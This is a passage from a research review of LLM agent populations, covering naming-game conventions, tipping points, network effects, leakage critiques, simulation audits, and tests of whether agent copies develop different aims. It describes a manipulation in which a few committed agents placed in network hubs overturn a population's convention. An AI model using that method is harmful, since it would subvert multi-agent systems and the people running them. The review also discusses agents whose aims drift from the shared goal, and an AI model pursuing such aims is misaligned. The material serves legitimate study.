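| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For all three Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q, as expected from its wins in the earlier runs. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude populations needed five committed agents to overturn either convention, which fits how weak the evidence was that they preferred M. Llama 2's 16 committed agents were two thirds of the population, so they were not actually a minority.

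The figures are not fully comparable between models. Llama 3 agents remembered three games, while agents using the other models remembered five. For Llama 3, the researchers first found the smallest group that could overturn Q, then gave groups the same amount of time to overturn M. For the other models, they allowed 30 population rounds, so a group that would have succeeded in round 40 counted as too small. They ran each Llama 3 experiment three times and each experiment with the other models ten times. In a population of 24, a difference of one agent changes the critical mass by about four percentage points.

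### Why a minority can be enough

A simple calculation shows why a small change in the number of committed agents can have such a large effect. Suppose again that ordinary agents use whichever name most of their last five partners used. Let f(p) be the chance that at least three of the five used the new name when its share of all choices is p. The earlier calculation gave f(0.6) = 0.68.

If a share c of agents are committed to the new name, its share of choices after everyone's memory has refreshed is

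c + (1 − c)f(p).

When 10% of agents are committed to a new name, the share of agents using it settles at about 11%, so almost nobody else switches. When 20% are committed, the share rises to 25%, then 28% and 31%, and continues until everyone uses the new name. Each convert makes it more likely that others will see a majority for the new name. In a very large population, the tipping point is about 16.5% committed agents.

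Agents with longer memories are harder to convert, because the new name must fill more of their records. The same calculation gives a tipping point of 11% for a memory of three games and 24% for a memory of eleven. Llama 3's shorter memory may be one reason its critical masses were so small.

The figure for eleven games is close to what researchers found in people. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. The groups played the same kind of face-naming game as in Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

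In the five groups with a committed minority below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with a minority of 25 to 31%, between 72 and 100% were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and in one comparison a single additional confederate was enough for the minority to succeed. A model in which players remembered 12 games and chose the name with the best expected reward predicted a critical mass of 24.3% in large populations.

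Among the language models, Claude came closest to this result, with 21% in both directions. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined success differently. Centola and colleagues required more than half of the ordinary players to switch, while Ashery and colleagues required 95% of recent games in the whole population to end in a match. The human study also did not test whether the new name, once established, would have been as hard to overturn as the old one. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold.

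### Who meets whom

Any two agents could meet in these experiments with language models. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead let agents play only with their neighbours in a network. They simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the responses Flint and colleagues had measured for four models and eleven word pairs.

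The study compared three kinds of network with a population in which any two agents could meet. In the first network, every agent had exactly four neighbours. In the second, the number of neighbours varied slightly. In the third, about half the agents had four or five neighbours, and a few hubs had up to 100.

The network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. In populations of 100,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four neighbours. The agents had the same response probabilities on both networks, so only the pattern of meetings could explain the reversal. Limiting agents to four neighbours also changed the usual winner between "tall" and "short".

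Limiting each agent to a few neighbours usually slowed agreement, by up to 12 times in one case, but could also make it possible. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "old" or "young" when everyone could meet. With four permanent neighbours each, they agreed in every run, typically within 80 population rounds. Agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the connections before every game, so agreement must have depended on repeated meetings between the same agents.

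In populations of 10,000, Passaro and colleagues also measured the critical mass, which they defined as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned a convention in at least half of 200 runs. All agents remembered five games, so these figures allow a fairer comparison between models than Ashery and colleagues' results. The table gives medians over the word pairs, with committed agents in random positions. The stronger word is the one that populations preferred when any two agents could meet.

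| Model | Stronger word, everyone can meet | Stronger word, four neighbours | Weaker word, everyone can meet | Weaker word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

These medians exclude conventions that collapsed without any committed agents, such as those in Llama populations that started with "her" or "short". Even without them, about 20 committed agents in 10,000 were enough to overturn the typical weaker word in a Llama population.

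When any agent could meet any other, the stronger word was harder to overturn in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the weaker word was harder in six, and four were ties. A word that usually wins from an empty start can therefore be the easier one to overturn, so tests of which convention emerges cannot replace tests of how stable it is.

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions were easier to overturn when agents had only a few neighbours, but Llama's stronger words became harder to overturn. An estimate from a population in which everyone can meet could therefore be wrong in either direction, though for most of these models it would overstate how secure conventions are.

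The position of the committed agents made an even larger difference. In the network with hubs, the median critical mass was 34.9% when they occupied the positions with the fewest neighbours, 16.0% in random positions and 2.6% in the hubs.

These three figures are closer than they seem, because agents with more neighbours play more games. An agent with 55 neighbours plays about 13 games per population round, compared with about one for an agent with four. By a rough calculation, the 2.6% of agents with the most neighbours fill about 16% of all places in games, as do the 34.9% with the fewest. In this network, whether a convention changed apparently depended on how often ordinary agents met a committed one. Someone who wanted to change a convention could achieve the same exposure with far fewer committed agents by placing them in hubs.

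Passaro and colleagues point out that such an attack would only require the committed agents to keep giving the same answer, without anyone tampering with the other agents or sending them hidden instructions. The simulations included no defences, though, and the agents could not recognize a partner that never changed its answer.

### What a test of one agent misses

A developer who tested Llama 3.1 with an empty record would conclude that it was neutral between Q and M, and would not expect M to win 40 times out of 40. A test with five Llama agents would likewise miss the reversal from "straight" to "gay", which began at six. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior researcher on the group size study, told Shamim Quadir (2026) of City St George's, University of London, that "testing a single group size is not enough either". Baronchelli recommends testing a range of sizes.

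The outcome can still be predicted, at least in part, from a single copy of the model. Flint and colleagues predicted what whole populations would do by measuring one model's responses to every record an agent could have. Each copy already preferred one word when given certain records, and interaction produced those records. A test with an empty record misses this preference because it doesn't include them.

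Such a complete test is practical only for very simple games. Two names and a memory of five games give 1,365 possible records, but ten names give more than 10 billion. Agents that exchange ordinary messages can have far more histories than anyone could list. Developers would have to test those agents in populations of several sizes, with the planned network of contacts and some agents that refuse to follow the majority. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new model. Even among the models in these naming games, which date from 2023 to early 2025, the same pair of words could lead to opposite conventions.

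## Are these results spontaneous, or built in by prompts and training data?

Researchers who study conventions call an outcome emergent when order across a whole group arises from local interactions, without central direction. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, add that the agents must have only local incentives. Under this strict definition, a result would not count as emergent if agents received a bonus for agreement across the whole population or were told which name was ahead. Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game did neither. Project Sid is a less clear case. Every prompt contained the same goal for the whole village, but nobody decided which agents would farm.

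A convention can be emergent even if the agents learned from their training data to copy a partner, because the definition does not require them to invent their own habits. Even when a result fits the definition, the model may have recognized the experiment and reproduced its known outcome, the prompt may have supplied the answer, or the measurement method may have created a pattern that is missing from the agents' behaviour.

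### Does the model recognize the game?

Language models are trained on text that includes many published experiments. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in the naming game may have repeated material from their training data. Data leakage means that a model's training data already contained the material of a test. They call leakage and spontaneous agreement "observationally equivalent" because both would produce the same observable behavior.

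Barrie and Törnberg showed the description of the game to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They did less well at predicting that everyone would end up with one choice, though many models predicted this. The last question also gave away part of the answer by implying that the game would converge.

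A separate objection is that consensus in this game is trivial. Barrie and Törnberg point to a rule in the program that cuts an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, which makes another match on that word more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game and reply that the hard part is getting from agreement within pairs to agreement across the population. If one pair settles on F, another settles on J, and all four agents keep their letters, the two pairs will never agree.

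The reply is right about this, and the objection has another weakness. The prompt offered every letter in each game, so the model could switch letters after a match. Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning did so more than half the time, while the tuned version almost never did. The tendency to repeat a successful choice therefore came largely from the model.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population. Every answer described a game between two players, as the prompt does. The "global" convergence the models predicted apparently referred to two partners repeatedly making the same choice. This is good evidence against the claim that the agents acted on knowledge of how populations converge. But both teams questioned the models outside the game. Some people in earlier naming games eventually guessed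 that their partner had changed. A model might infer the same from a record full of mismatches, but neither team tested this.

The reply's other main argument is that recognizing the game cannot explain which convention wins or how it changes. If agents were following a script that fixed the letter in advance, committed minorities could not have made them switch to another, and Llama 3.1 populations would not have abandoned Q when no committed agents were present. Remembering published studies also would not explain why M usually beats Q, or why the strength of that bias varies between models.

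These results rule out a fixed script, but the model could still have learned from text about games a general habit of choosing whatever recent partners chose. That habit would produce agreement and also let a minority overturn it. Training could also have given Llama its tendency to favour M after certain records, even if no training text mentioned the experiment.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A model that has read about experiments on people is poor independent evidence of how people behave. But if a group of models agrees because its members learned to coordinate, the agreement is still real, and anyone who deploys the group has to deal with it. Barrie and Törnberg themselves draw a parallel with economics students, who are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

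Neither side has shown whether recognition changes what agents choose. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the prompt may override what a model remembers, but concede that this is hard to test conclusively.

### Changing the payoffs and the order of names

One way to separate memory from reasoning is to change a familiar game so that copying the published result is no longer a good strategy. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on a changed version of the ultimatum game. In the usual game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People often reject low offers. In the changed version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting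 it. Each model faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points.

Only the one model with special training in reasoning started accepting offers at the right point. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold. Another acquired a threshold only after the change, and set it at the value typical of people. That model seems to have relied on memory rather than the payoffs. The others may have failed simply because they misunderstood the rules, as all 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

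Bin Tareaf ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, and conventions seemed to form without negotiation. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Much of the agreement in the first setup therefore came from a preference that all the copies shared. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every agent in every game, so their results don't have this problem.

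A shared preference can make copies behave alike even if they ignore one another. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, compare such cases to animals in a dry landscape that all drink from the same pool. They propose three tests for a norm:

1. Behaviour becomes more uniform across the group.
2. The uniformity depends on agents' reactions to one another. It should disappear when they can no longer reward or punish each other, unless they have already internalized it.
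3. Repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different behaviours.

Under the third test, Llama 3's agreement on M over Q would not count as a norm, because every run ended with agreement on M. Claude's agreement would count, because some of its populations settled on Q. Llama 3 agents still influenced one another, but the model in effect determined the outcome in advance.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

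*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. Its name comes from six criteria:

- **Profile:** the agents have different backgrounds or characters.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another, rather than to summaries written by the researchers.
- **Memory:** they retain information between rounds.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt does not steer them towards the expected result.
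- **Unawareness:** models cannot identify the experiment from its instructions.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theory.

91.1% of the simulations failed at least one criterion, and only 14 met all six. The papers left out information needed to judge many of the others. Six recent models identified the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot study, so newer models may be better at recognizing experiments. Steering was especially common in research on collaboration and division of labour, where only 27.8% of the simulations described in enough detail to judge met the criterion for minimal control, compared with 46.7% overall.

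The researchers then reran five experiments with fewer cues.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading labels | Groups matching the theory fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
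| Passing on a message | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages changed faster |
| Following the majority | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Replaced friend counts with conversations | A few agents still became far more popular than most |

Four of the five effects weakened and one survived. The paper's summary claim that collective phenomena often vanish or reverse is too strong for the fake news experiment, where a third of agents still believed the story. Some reruns also made the task harder. Agents that have to work out who their friends are may fail to match a theory because they guess wrong. In a further test of this case, however, conversation alone made little difference, but hiding the experiment's purpose made a large one.

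A population of identical copies violates the profile criterion by design. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves, so the audit does not discredit these experiments as evidence of how copies behave. Its rule for detecting steering is still useful. An instruction counts as steering if the simulation could run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear.

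Project Sid's instruction to keep the same subgoal could be removed to test whether the results depend on it, because the village could run without it. The same test could be applied to a line in the naming game's prompt that reminds the model that examining the history is important. The reward for matching seems less essential, since Tanaka's agents agreed without any points.

Even the layout of a prompt can change how agents behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The prompts described the same payoff-maximizing character in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with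 the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one point with DeepSeek V3.2.

Conventions may be more robust than cooperation. Bin Tareaf rated convention formation as the only robust finding in 9,115 runs, although one model formed no conventions when the agents' character was presented as a table. De Nobili and colleagues cite a study of agents on a grid in which rewording the prompt changed individual response rates but left the overall pattern much the same.

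### Human influence on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, it can be hard even to find out what prompts the agents were given. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, its agents had apparently founded a crustacean-themed religion, debated their own consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. But the site's database was unsecured, so people could post under any agent's name. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

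Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of exactly four hours give 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours, which also average four hours, give 1.06.

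Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.0. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four probably began with human involvement, one followed the site's suggestions, and one was unclear.

The 15.3% figure probably underestimates how many agents ran by themselves, because an agent may wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at random with probability p each time it wakes, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p) in the long run. An agent that posts half the time would score 0.71 and land in the unclear middle group, even though nobody had prompted it. Outages can raise the score more. A single 48-hour gap among twenty gaps of four hours gives a score of about 1.5.

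Li found some support for the method in a 44-hour shutdown of the site that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours after it reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. But neither promotional language nor the characteristics of owners' accounts was related to timing, so these two checks did not confirm the classification.

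Regular timing is also weak evidence of where an agent's opinions came from. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which draws on interviews with owners, found that owners influenced their agents mainly through source material, general direction and constraints, rather than by controlling individual posts. An agent can therefore post without any prompting and still express views that a person gave it. Because the agents started with different instructions, Moltbook cannot be used to determine whether identical copies would come to differ.

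### How labelling can create roles

A program can count how many agents chose M, but deciding whether an agent is a farmer takes judgment. Project Sid used GPT-4o to make that judgment. A model that has to name a role for every agent will usually name one even for an agent with no settled role.

A lasting difference in how agents describe their work can look like a division of labour. Suppose two agents tend the same field, and one writes that it is protecting the food supply while the other writes that it is growing wheat. A labelling model might call the first a guard and the second a farmer. Each agent reads its earlier wording in its context and tends to repeat it, so the labels stay the same too. Counts of the agents' actions are a partial safeguard, but Altera also used the labels to sort those counts.

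The PIMMUR audit shows how much a result can depend on the labelling model. Six models judged whether the same set of prompts steered agents towards the expected result. GPT-5.6 passed 28.0% of the simulations and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73.1%. The researchers also compared the models' judgments with people's, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

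When models classified papers as belonging in the review or not, they agreed with people in 97.0% of cases (κ = 0.91, with 67.3% agreement expected by chance). When they classified whether prompts steered agents, κ averaged only 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. Naming an agent's role is more like the second task because it requires interpretation.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that using one language model to judge another can also be circular. Models tend to favour their own output, and they may share the same associations between words and jobs. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective assessments by people or models. They place Project Sid among the studies that argued from a general similarity to human behaviour, without rigorous benchmarks.

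### Controls that would answer the doubts

| Control | How it works | Sign that the result was built in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense labels | Replace meaningful names with random strings | The same string wins nearly every run |
| Hidden framing | Disguise the experiment, or change the payoffs so that the known result loses points | Agents still produce the known result |
| Shuffled histories | Give agents records from other runs that had different outcomes | The group agrees or specializes just as well |
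| Blind human coding | People classify agents' actions without knowing the agent, the condition or the expected result | The roles disappear, or the coders disagree |
| Repeated runs | Run the experiment many times with several models and wordings | The result depends on one model or wording |

Researchers often use nonsense labels, but they usually test them for bias on agents with no record of earlier games. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, for example, examined 2,000 first choices by agents without memory. This test would have missed Llama 3.1's preference for M, so researchers should also test agents that are given records of earlier games.

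Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game would work, because a model can recognize its structure behind unfamiliar symbols. Changing the payoffs avoids this problem, because the remembered answer then loses points even if the model recognizes the game. Bin Tareaf does this in a version of the naming game that rewards mismatches. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests another option, using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B. These models could not have read about later experiments, though they would still know that people follow customs and have occupations.

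Replacing agents' histories with those of other groups would test whether agents respond to their own group. In the naming game, agents given records from unrelated runs should fail to agree on a name unless they share a preference. In Project Sid, the same test would use summaries from another village.

Repeated runs are the simplest control, but an earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that most studies relied on a single run. Altera ran its village three times. Even if agents specialized in all three runs, that would be weak evidence that they usually do, because three successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time if specialization failed in 63% of runs. Thirty successes in a row would have about the same chance if specialization failed in only 10% of runs.

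## What would show that copies have different aims and not just different jobs?

Suppose one copy in a village farms and another mines. They may also differ in their subgoals, beliefs or aims. Their subgoals differ if the farmer wants a steady food supply and the miner wants enough iron for tools, even if both want the village to do well. Their beliefs differ if the miner, after talking to the blacksmith every day, thinks the village is short of ore while the farmer thinks it is short of food. Their aims differ if the miner would keep collecting ore even when it knew that this made the village worse off.

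Observers see only what agents do and write. Altera could read its villagers' written subgoals, but a subgoal about food does not show whether a farmer would ever put food ahead of the village's interests. An aim here is a pattern in an agent's choices, so an agent can have one whether or not it feels anything.

### Specialists who agree on everything

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of groups whose members all want the same outcome. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Common beliefs means, roughly, that they would draw the same conclusions from the same information. The theory addresses how a team should distribute tasks and information, and which rules its members should then follow.

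Suppose two villagers share a payoff of 10 if one farms and the other mines, and 4 if both do the same job. If one farms, both do best when the other mines. They have different jobs, but they rank every outcome the same way. They can still fail to coordinate. If each picks a job at random, they do the same job half the time and get 7 on average. The copies that kept choosing the same targets in Yuan and colleagues' experiment had this kind of coordination problem, which is not evidence of conflicting aims.

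Different information can also make teammates look as if they disagree. Suppose the mine floods one day in five, only the miner can see this, and mining on a flooded day lowers the shared payoff to 3. The best rule is for the miner to mine on dry days and help on the farm on flooded ones, which yields an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, compared with 8.6 for mining every day. Both villagers would choose this rule in advance, but a farmer that hasn't heard about a flood sees only that the miner has stopped mining.

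Team theory assumes that all members share one payoff. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considers an organization whose payoff function reflects the goals of its head. A population of copies whose prompts all state the same goal resembles such an organization, since a researcher wrote the goal. Experiments are needed to show whether the agents act on that goal when their work gives them reason to act against it.

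### When ore and the village conflict

Now suppose the miner can stay underground longer and bring up extra ore worth 1 to the village, but food worth 3 would then rot because nobody would help with the harvest, so the village's payoff would fall from 10 to 8. The miner would stay underground if ore had become its aim, but not if it still held the common goal.

There are also cases in between. Let w be the value that the miner puts on the extra ore for its own sake, in addition to what the ore is worth to the village. If the extra ore costs the village c in food, the miner accepts when

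1 + w > c.

| Miner | Cost of 0.5 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 3 | Cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the village (w = 0) | Accepts | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Also cares somewhat about ore (w = 1.5) | Accepts | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Also cares a lot about ore (w = 3) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |

At the original cost of 3, a miner with w = 1.5 declines and looks entirely loyal. A researcher could expose it by varying the cost to find where the miner accepts about half the time, then subtracting 1 from that cost to estimate w.

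This works only if the miner knows what the ore is worth. A miner that wrongly believes the ore is worth 4 to the village will accept a cost of 3 for the village's sake. If b is the value it believes the ore has for the village, it accepts when b + w > c, so researchers can infer only the sum of b and w from its choices. They need some other way to tell a mistaken belief from a different aim.

### Ants with the same genes and different jobs

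Clonal raider ants divide up work although they have almost no genetic conflict of interest. Their colonies have no queen, and every worker can lay eggs and do all the other tasks. *Behavioural individuality determines infection risk in clonal ant colonies* reports a relatedness of 0.996 within a colony, where 1 would mean genetically identical. An ant that forages and one that tends larvae therefore help almost the same genes to survive.

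In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour at the onset of group living*, Ulrich and colleagues (2018) tracked ants in colonies of up to 16. Even in colonies of six, the ants differed in what they did, and each was fairly consistent. Larger colonies had more specialized workers, kept conditions in the colony more stable and had higher fitness per ant. In the researchers' model, most of the extra stability came from group size itself and only a smaller part from the division of labour.

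*The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants* reports that a standard model reproduced the result with only small built-in differences between ants, although the researchers had expected to need social interactions to explain it. In this model, each ant starts a task when the need for it passes that ant's threshold. The ant with the lowest threshold for hungry larvae goes out for food first, and its work reduces the need before the others respond. A later study of the same species, *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor in social insects*, concluded that this model is not enough to explain how the ants divide their work.

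Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, measured how readily each ant attacked separately from how often it had the chance. They put a dead ant of another species into colonies of four or eight workers, three times each, and counted how often each worker met the intruder and tried to sting it. In one trial, an ant met it 14 times and never stung, while another tried to sting it in 13 of 18 encounters. Ants that explored more met the intruder more often but were not significantly more aggressive once they met it. In colonies of eight, the correlation between ants' rankings was 0.28 from the first trial to the second and 0.46 from the second to the third, so the differences lasted to some extent. Studies of simulated villages need to make the same separation, because a miner that lives beside the mine will collect more ore than a farmer even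 if both would choose the same way when given the same options.

Animals that share nearly all their genes can still need enforcement. Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows* (2013) describes how workers drag out and kill nestmates that lay eggs when the colony should be feeding larvae. Daniel Kronauer, one of the researchers, compares this to an immune system attacking cancer cells. Because the ants are almost genetically identical, the researchers interpret the killings as a way to keep the colony working rather than as competition over whose offspring survive.

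The ants are good evidence that lasting roles do not require opposed interests, but they provide little evidence about whether copies of a language model share an aim. Ants have common interests in an evolutionary sense, because the same genes benefit from their work. Copies with the same weights have no comparable stake in one another's success, and a user can give two of them opposing instructions. The ants also differ at least partly in their bodies (the killed ants had more egg-producing tubes in their ovaries than usual), while copies with fixed weights differ only in their contexts.

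### Would copies keep the same values?

Writers on the future of AI have considered this question for minds much more capable than today's language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined emulations, software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such groups, Shulman argued, would outcompete more self-interested emulations, partly because their members would accept deletion whenever a fresh copy could do the next task better.

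Copies made from one saved emulation would start with the same motives. An organization could first test some of them with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. But Shulman did not expect copies to keep their values automatically, because different experiences might change them. Shulman therefore proposed deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a new one from the same saved state. Conflict could still arise between superorganisms with different origins. Shulman suggested enforcing treaties between two of them with inspection teams that had members from both.

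In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this would discard what copies learn on the job. A single version that is good at the average task may be much worse at each task than a copy that has adapted to it. If copies adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the changes could be expensive. Hanson also argued that people with the same values can still coordinate badly, and that contracts and property rights achieve much of what Shulman wanted from shared values. But he agreed that workers copied from the same trained emulation would find it easier to coordinate on values.

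A similar trade-off applies to language agents. Clearing an agent's memory returns it to the state every copy starts in, but also removes the experience that made it a good miner. Keeping the memory preserves the skill, along with anything else that built up during the work.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicts that all the copies of one emulated person, which the book calls a clan, would trust one another more than people trust their families or identical twins. Clans would maintain some of this harmony deliberately, by keeping their members from arguing or competing with one another. Copied teams would also quickly develop distinct cultures, and most emulations would identify more with their job and team than with their clan. So Hanson expects copies to trust one another without expecting them all to care about the same things. Hanson worries more about conflict between clans and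 the organizations that employ them. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that firms and cities would watch for copies that favour their own clan and would avoid relying too heavily on one clan.

Dwarkesh Patel is the most optimistic about unity within an organization. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. Google would have no principal-agent problem among its employees, meaning that none would use company time to pursue anything but the company's profits. A central model would send out specialized versions of itself and absorb what they learned. Unlike Shulman's deletions, this would preserve the learning, but it could also spread any change in values that came with it.

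Patel expects AIs to specialize heavily in skills and functions but gives little reason why specialized versions would keep the original's aims. He gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. In a footnote, he also predicts a more severe principal-agent problem between the AIs that run the company and its outside shareholders, who would know almost nothing by comparison, so even copies that agreed with one another might disagree with their owners.

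### Does work change the worker?

In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argues that differences in talent are often more the effect of the division of labour than its cause. He compares a philosopher with a street porter, who were perhaps very much alike until they were about six or eight. Then they took up different occupations, and their talents grew apart until the philosopher, out of vanity, would admit hardly any resemblance.

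This passage is about abilities and habits, not what people ultimately want. Smith's specialists also have separate interests from the start. The baker supplies bread to earn a living, so the division of labour did not break up a team with a common goal.

Later in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith makes the stronger claim that people whose whole lives consist of a few simple operations lose the habit of using their minds. Unless the government works to prevent it, they become unable to feel generous or tender sentiments or to judge their country's wider interests, and they come to abhor a soldier's life. The loss of sentiment and courage comes close to a change in aims, but someone who cannot judge the country's interests may neglect them while still caring about them. Likewise, a copy working as a miner, with only tunnels and ore in its context, might accept a bad trade because it has lost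 track of what the village needs.

Copies with fixed weights cannot lose abilities through years of dull work, so Smith's mechanism does not apply to them directly. Their equivalent of habit is a growing record of past actions. A researcher can edit that record, and so can test a copy's aims in ways that would be impossible with a porter.

### Tests for different aims

Researchers can do with language agents roughly what Shulman imagined for emulations. They can save a miner's complete context, start many copies from it, and put each in a different situation without disturbing the village. The context should come from an agent that has worked in its role for a long time, because a copy without that history would lack any aim the agent acquired on the job.

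The miner may favour ore because it is misinformed, because it repeats what is most common in its memory, or because getting ore has become its aim. These explanations predict different behaviour.

| Why the miner favours ore | It learns the true values and can dig extra ore at a loss to the village | The mine closes, but a trader sells ore at the same loss | It must farm because the village needs food |
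|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Declines | Does not buy | Farms |
| Habit of mining | May dig anyway | Does not buy | May drift back to the mine |
| Ore is its aim | Digs | Buys | Looks for ways to get ore |

Choices that conflict with the common goal would suggest that copies have different aims. To test for this, one copy of the miner could choose whether to dig while another, started from the same context, predicts how digging would affect the village. If the second predicts a fall from 10 to 8 and the first digs anyway, the first probably doesn't mistakenly believe that digging helps the village. The test uses separate copies because making the prediction might remind the miner of the common goal.

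A miner might also accept a bad trade because the model tends to say yes. To check, researchers could offer it the chance to give up ore worth 1 to save food worth 3. A miner that holds the common goal should accept, while one with a strong enough aim for ore should refuse. They should make the farmer the same offers. If the farmer values ore as much as the miner does, the preference probably comes from the model or the shared prompt, not the role. If the miner's own prompt tells it to collect as much ore as possible, accepting a bad trade may show only that it follows instructions.

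Researchers could test this by exchanging or removing copies' memories. If a farmer and a miner swapped jobs after researchers exchanged their complete memories, the cause could be facts, habits or aims in those memories. Exchanging only some entries is more informative. If the miner stops favouring ore after receiving the farmer's records of the village's supplies, its beliefs probably caused the preference. If it still favours ore until researchers remove entries such as "I am the village's miner", its description of itself matters more.

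Removing entries from an agent's memory can also mislead. An agent that has lost its notes may decline to dig because it no longer knows where the ore is. And a preference that disappears with the memory could still have been an aim, since it would affect the village for as long as the agent kept that memory. In copies with separately trained weights, such as Mao and Perrault's cleaners and eaters, an aim could outlast the memory.

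Researchers could also reassign a miner to farming when the village needs food more than ore. A miner that holds the common goal should accept, provided that switching helps the village enough to make up for the time lost learning a new job. Otherwise it might have good reasons to object, such as already having a pickaxe and knowing the tunnels. Obedience is ambiguous too, because the model may follow the new instruction whatever it would otherwise pursue. Researchers could wait until the former miner has farmed for a while and then repeat the ore offers. If it still overvalues ore, its old job has had a lasting effect, whereas if it now overvalues food, its preferences follow its current job.

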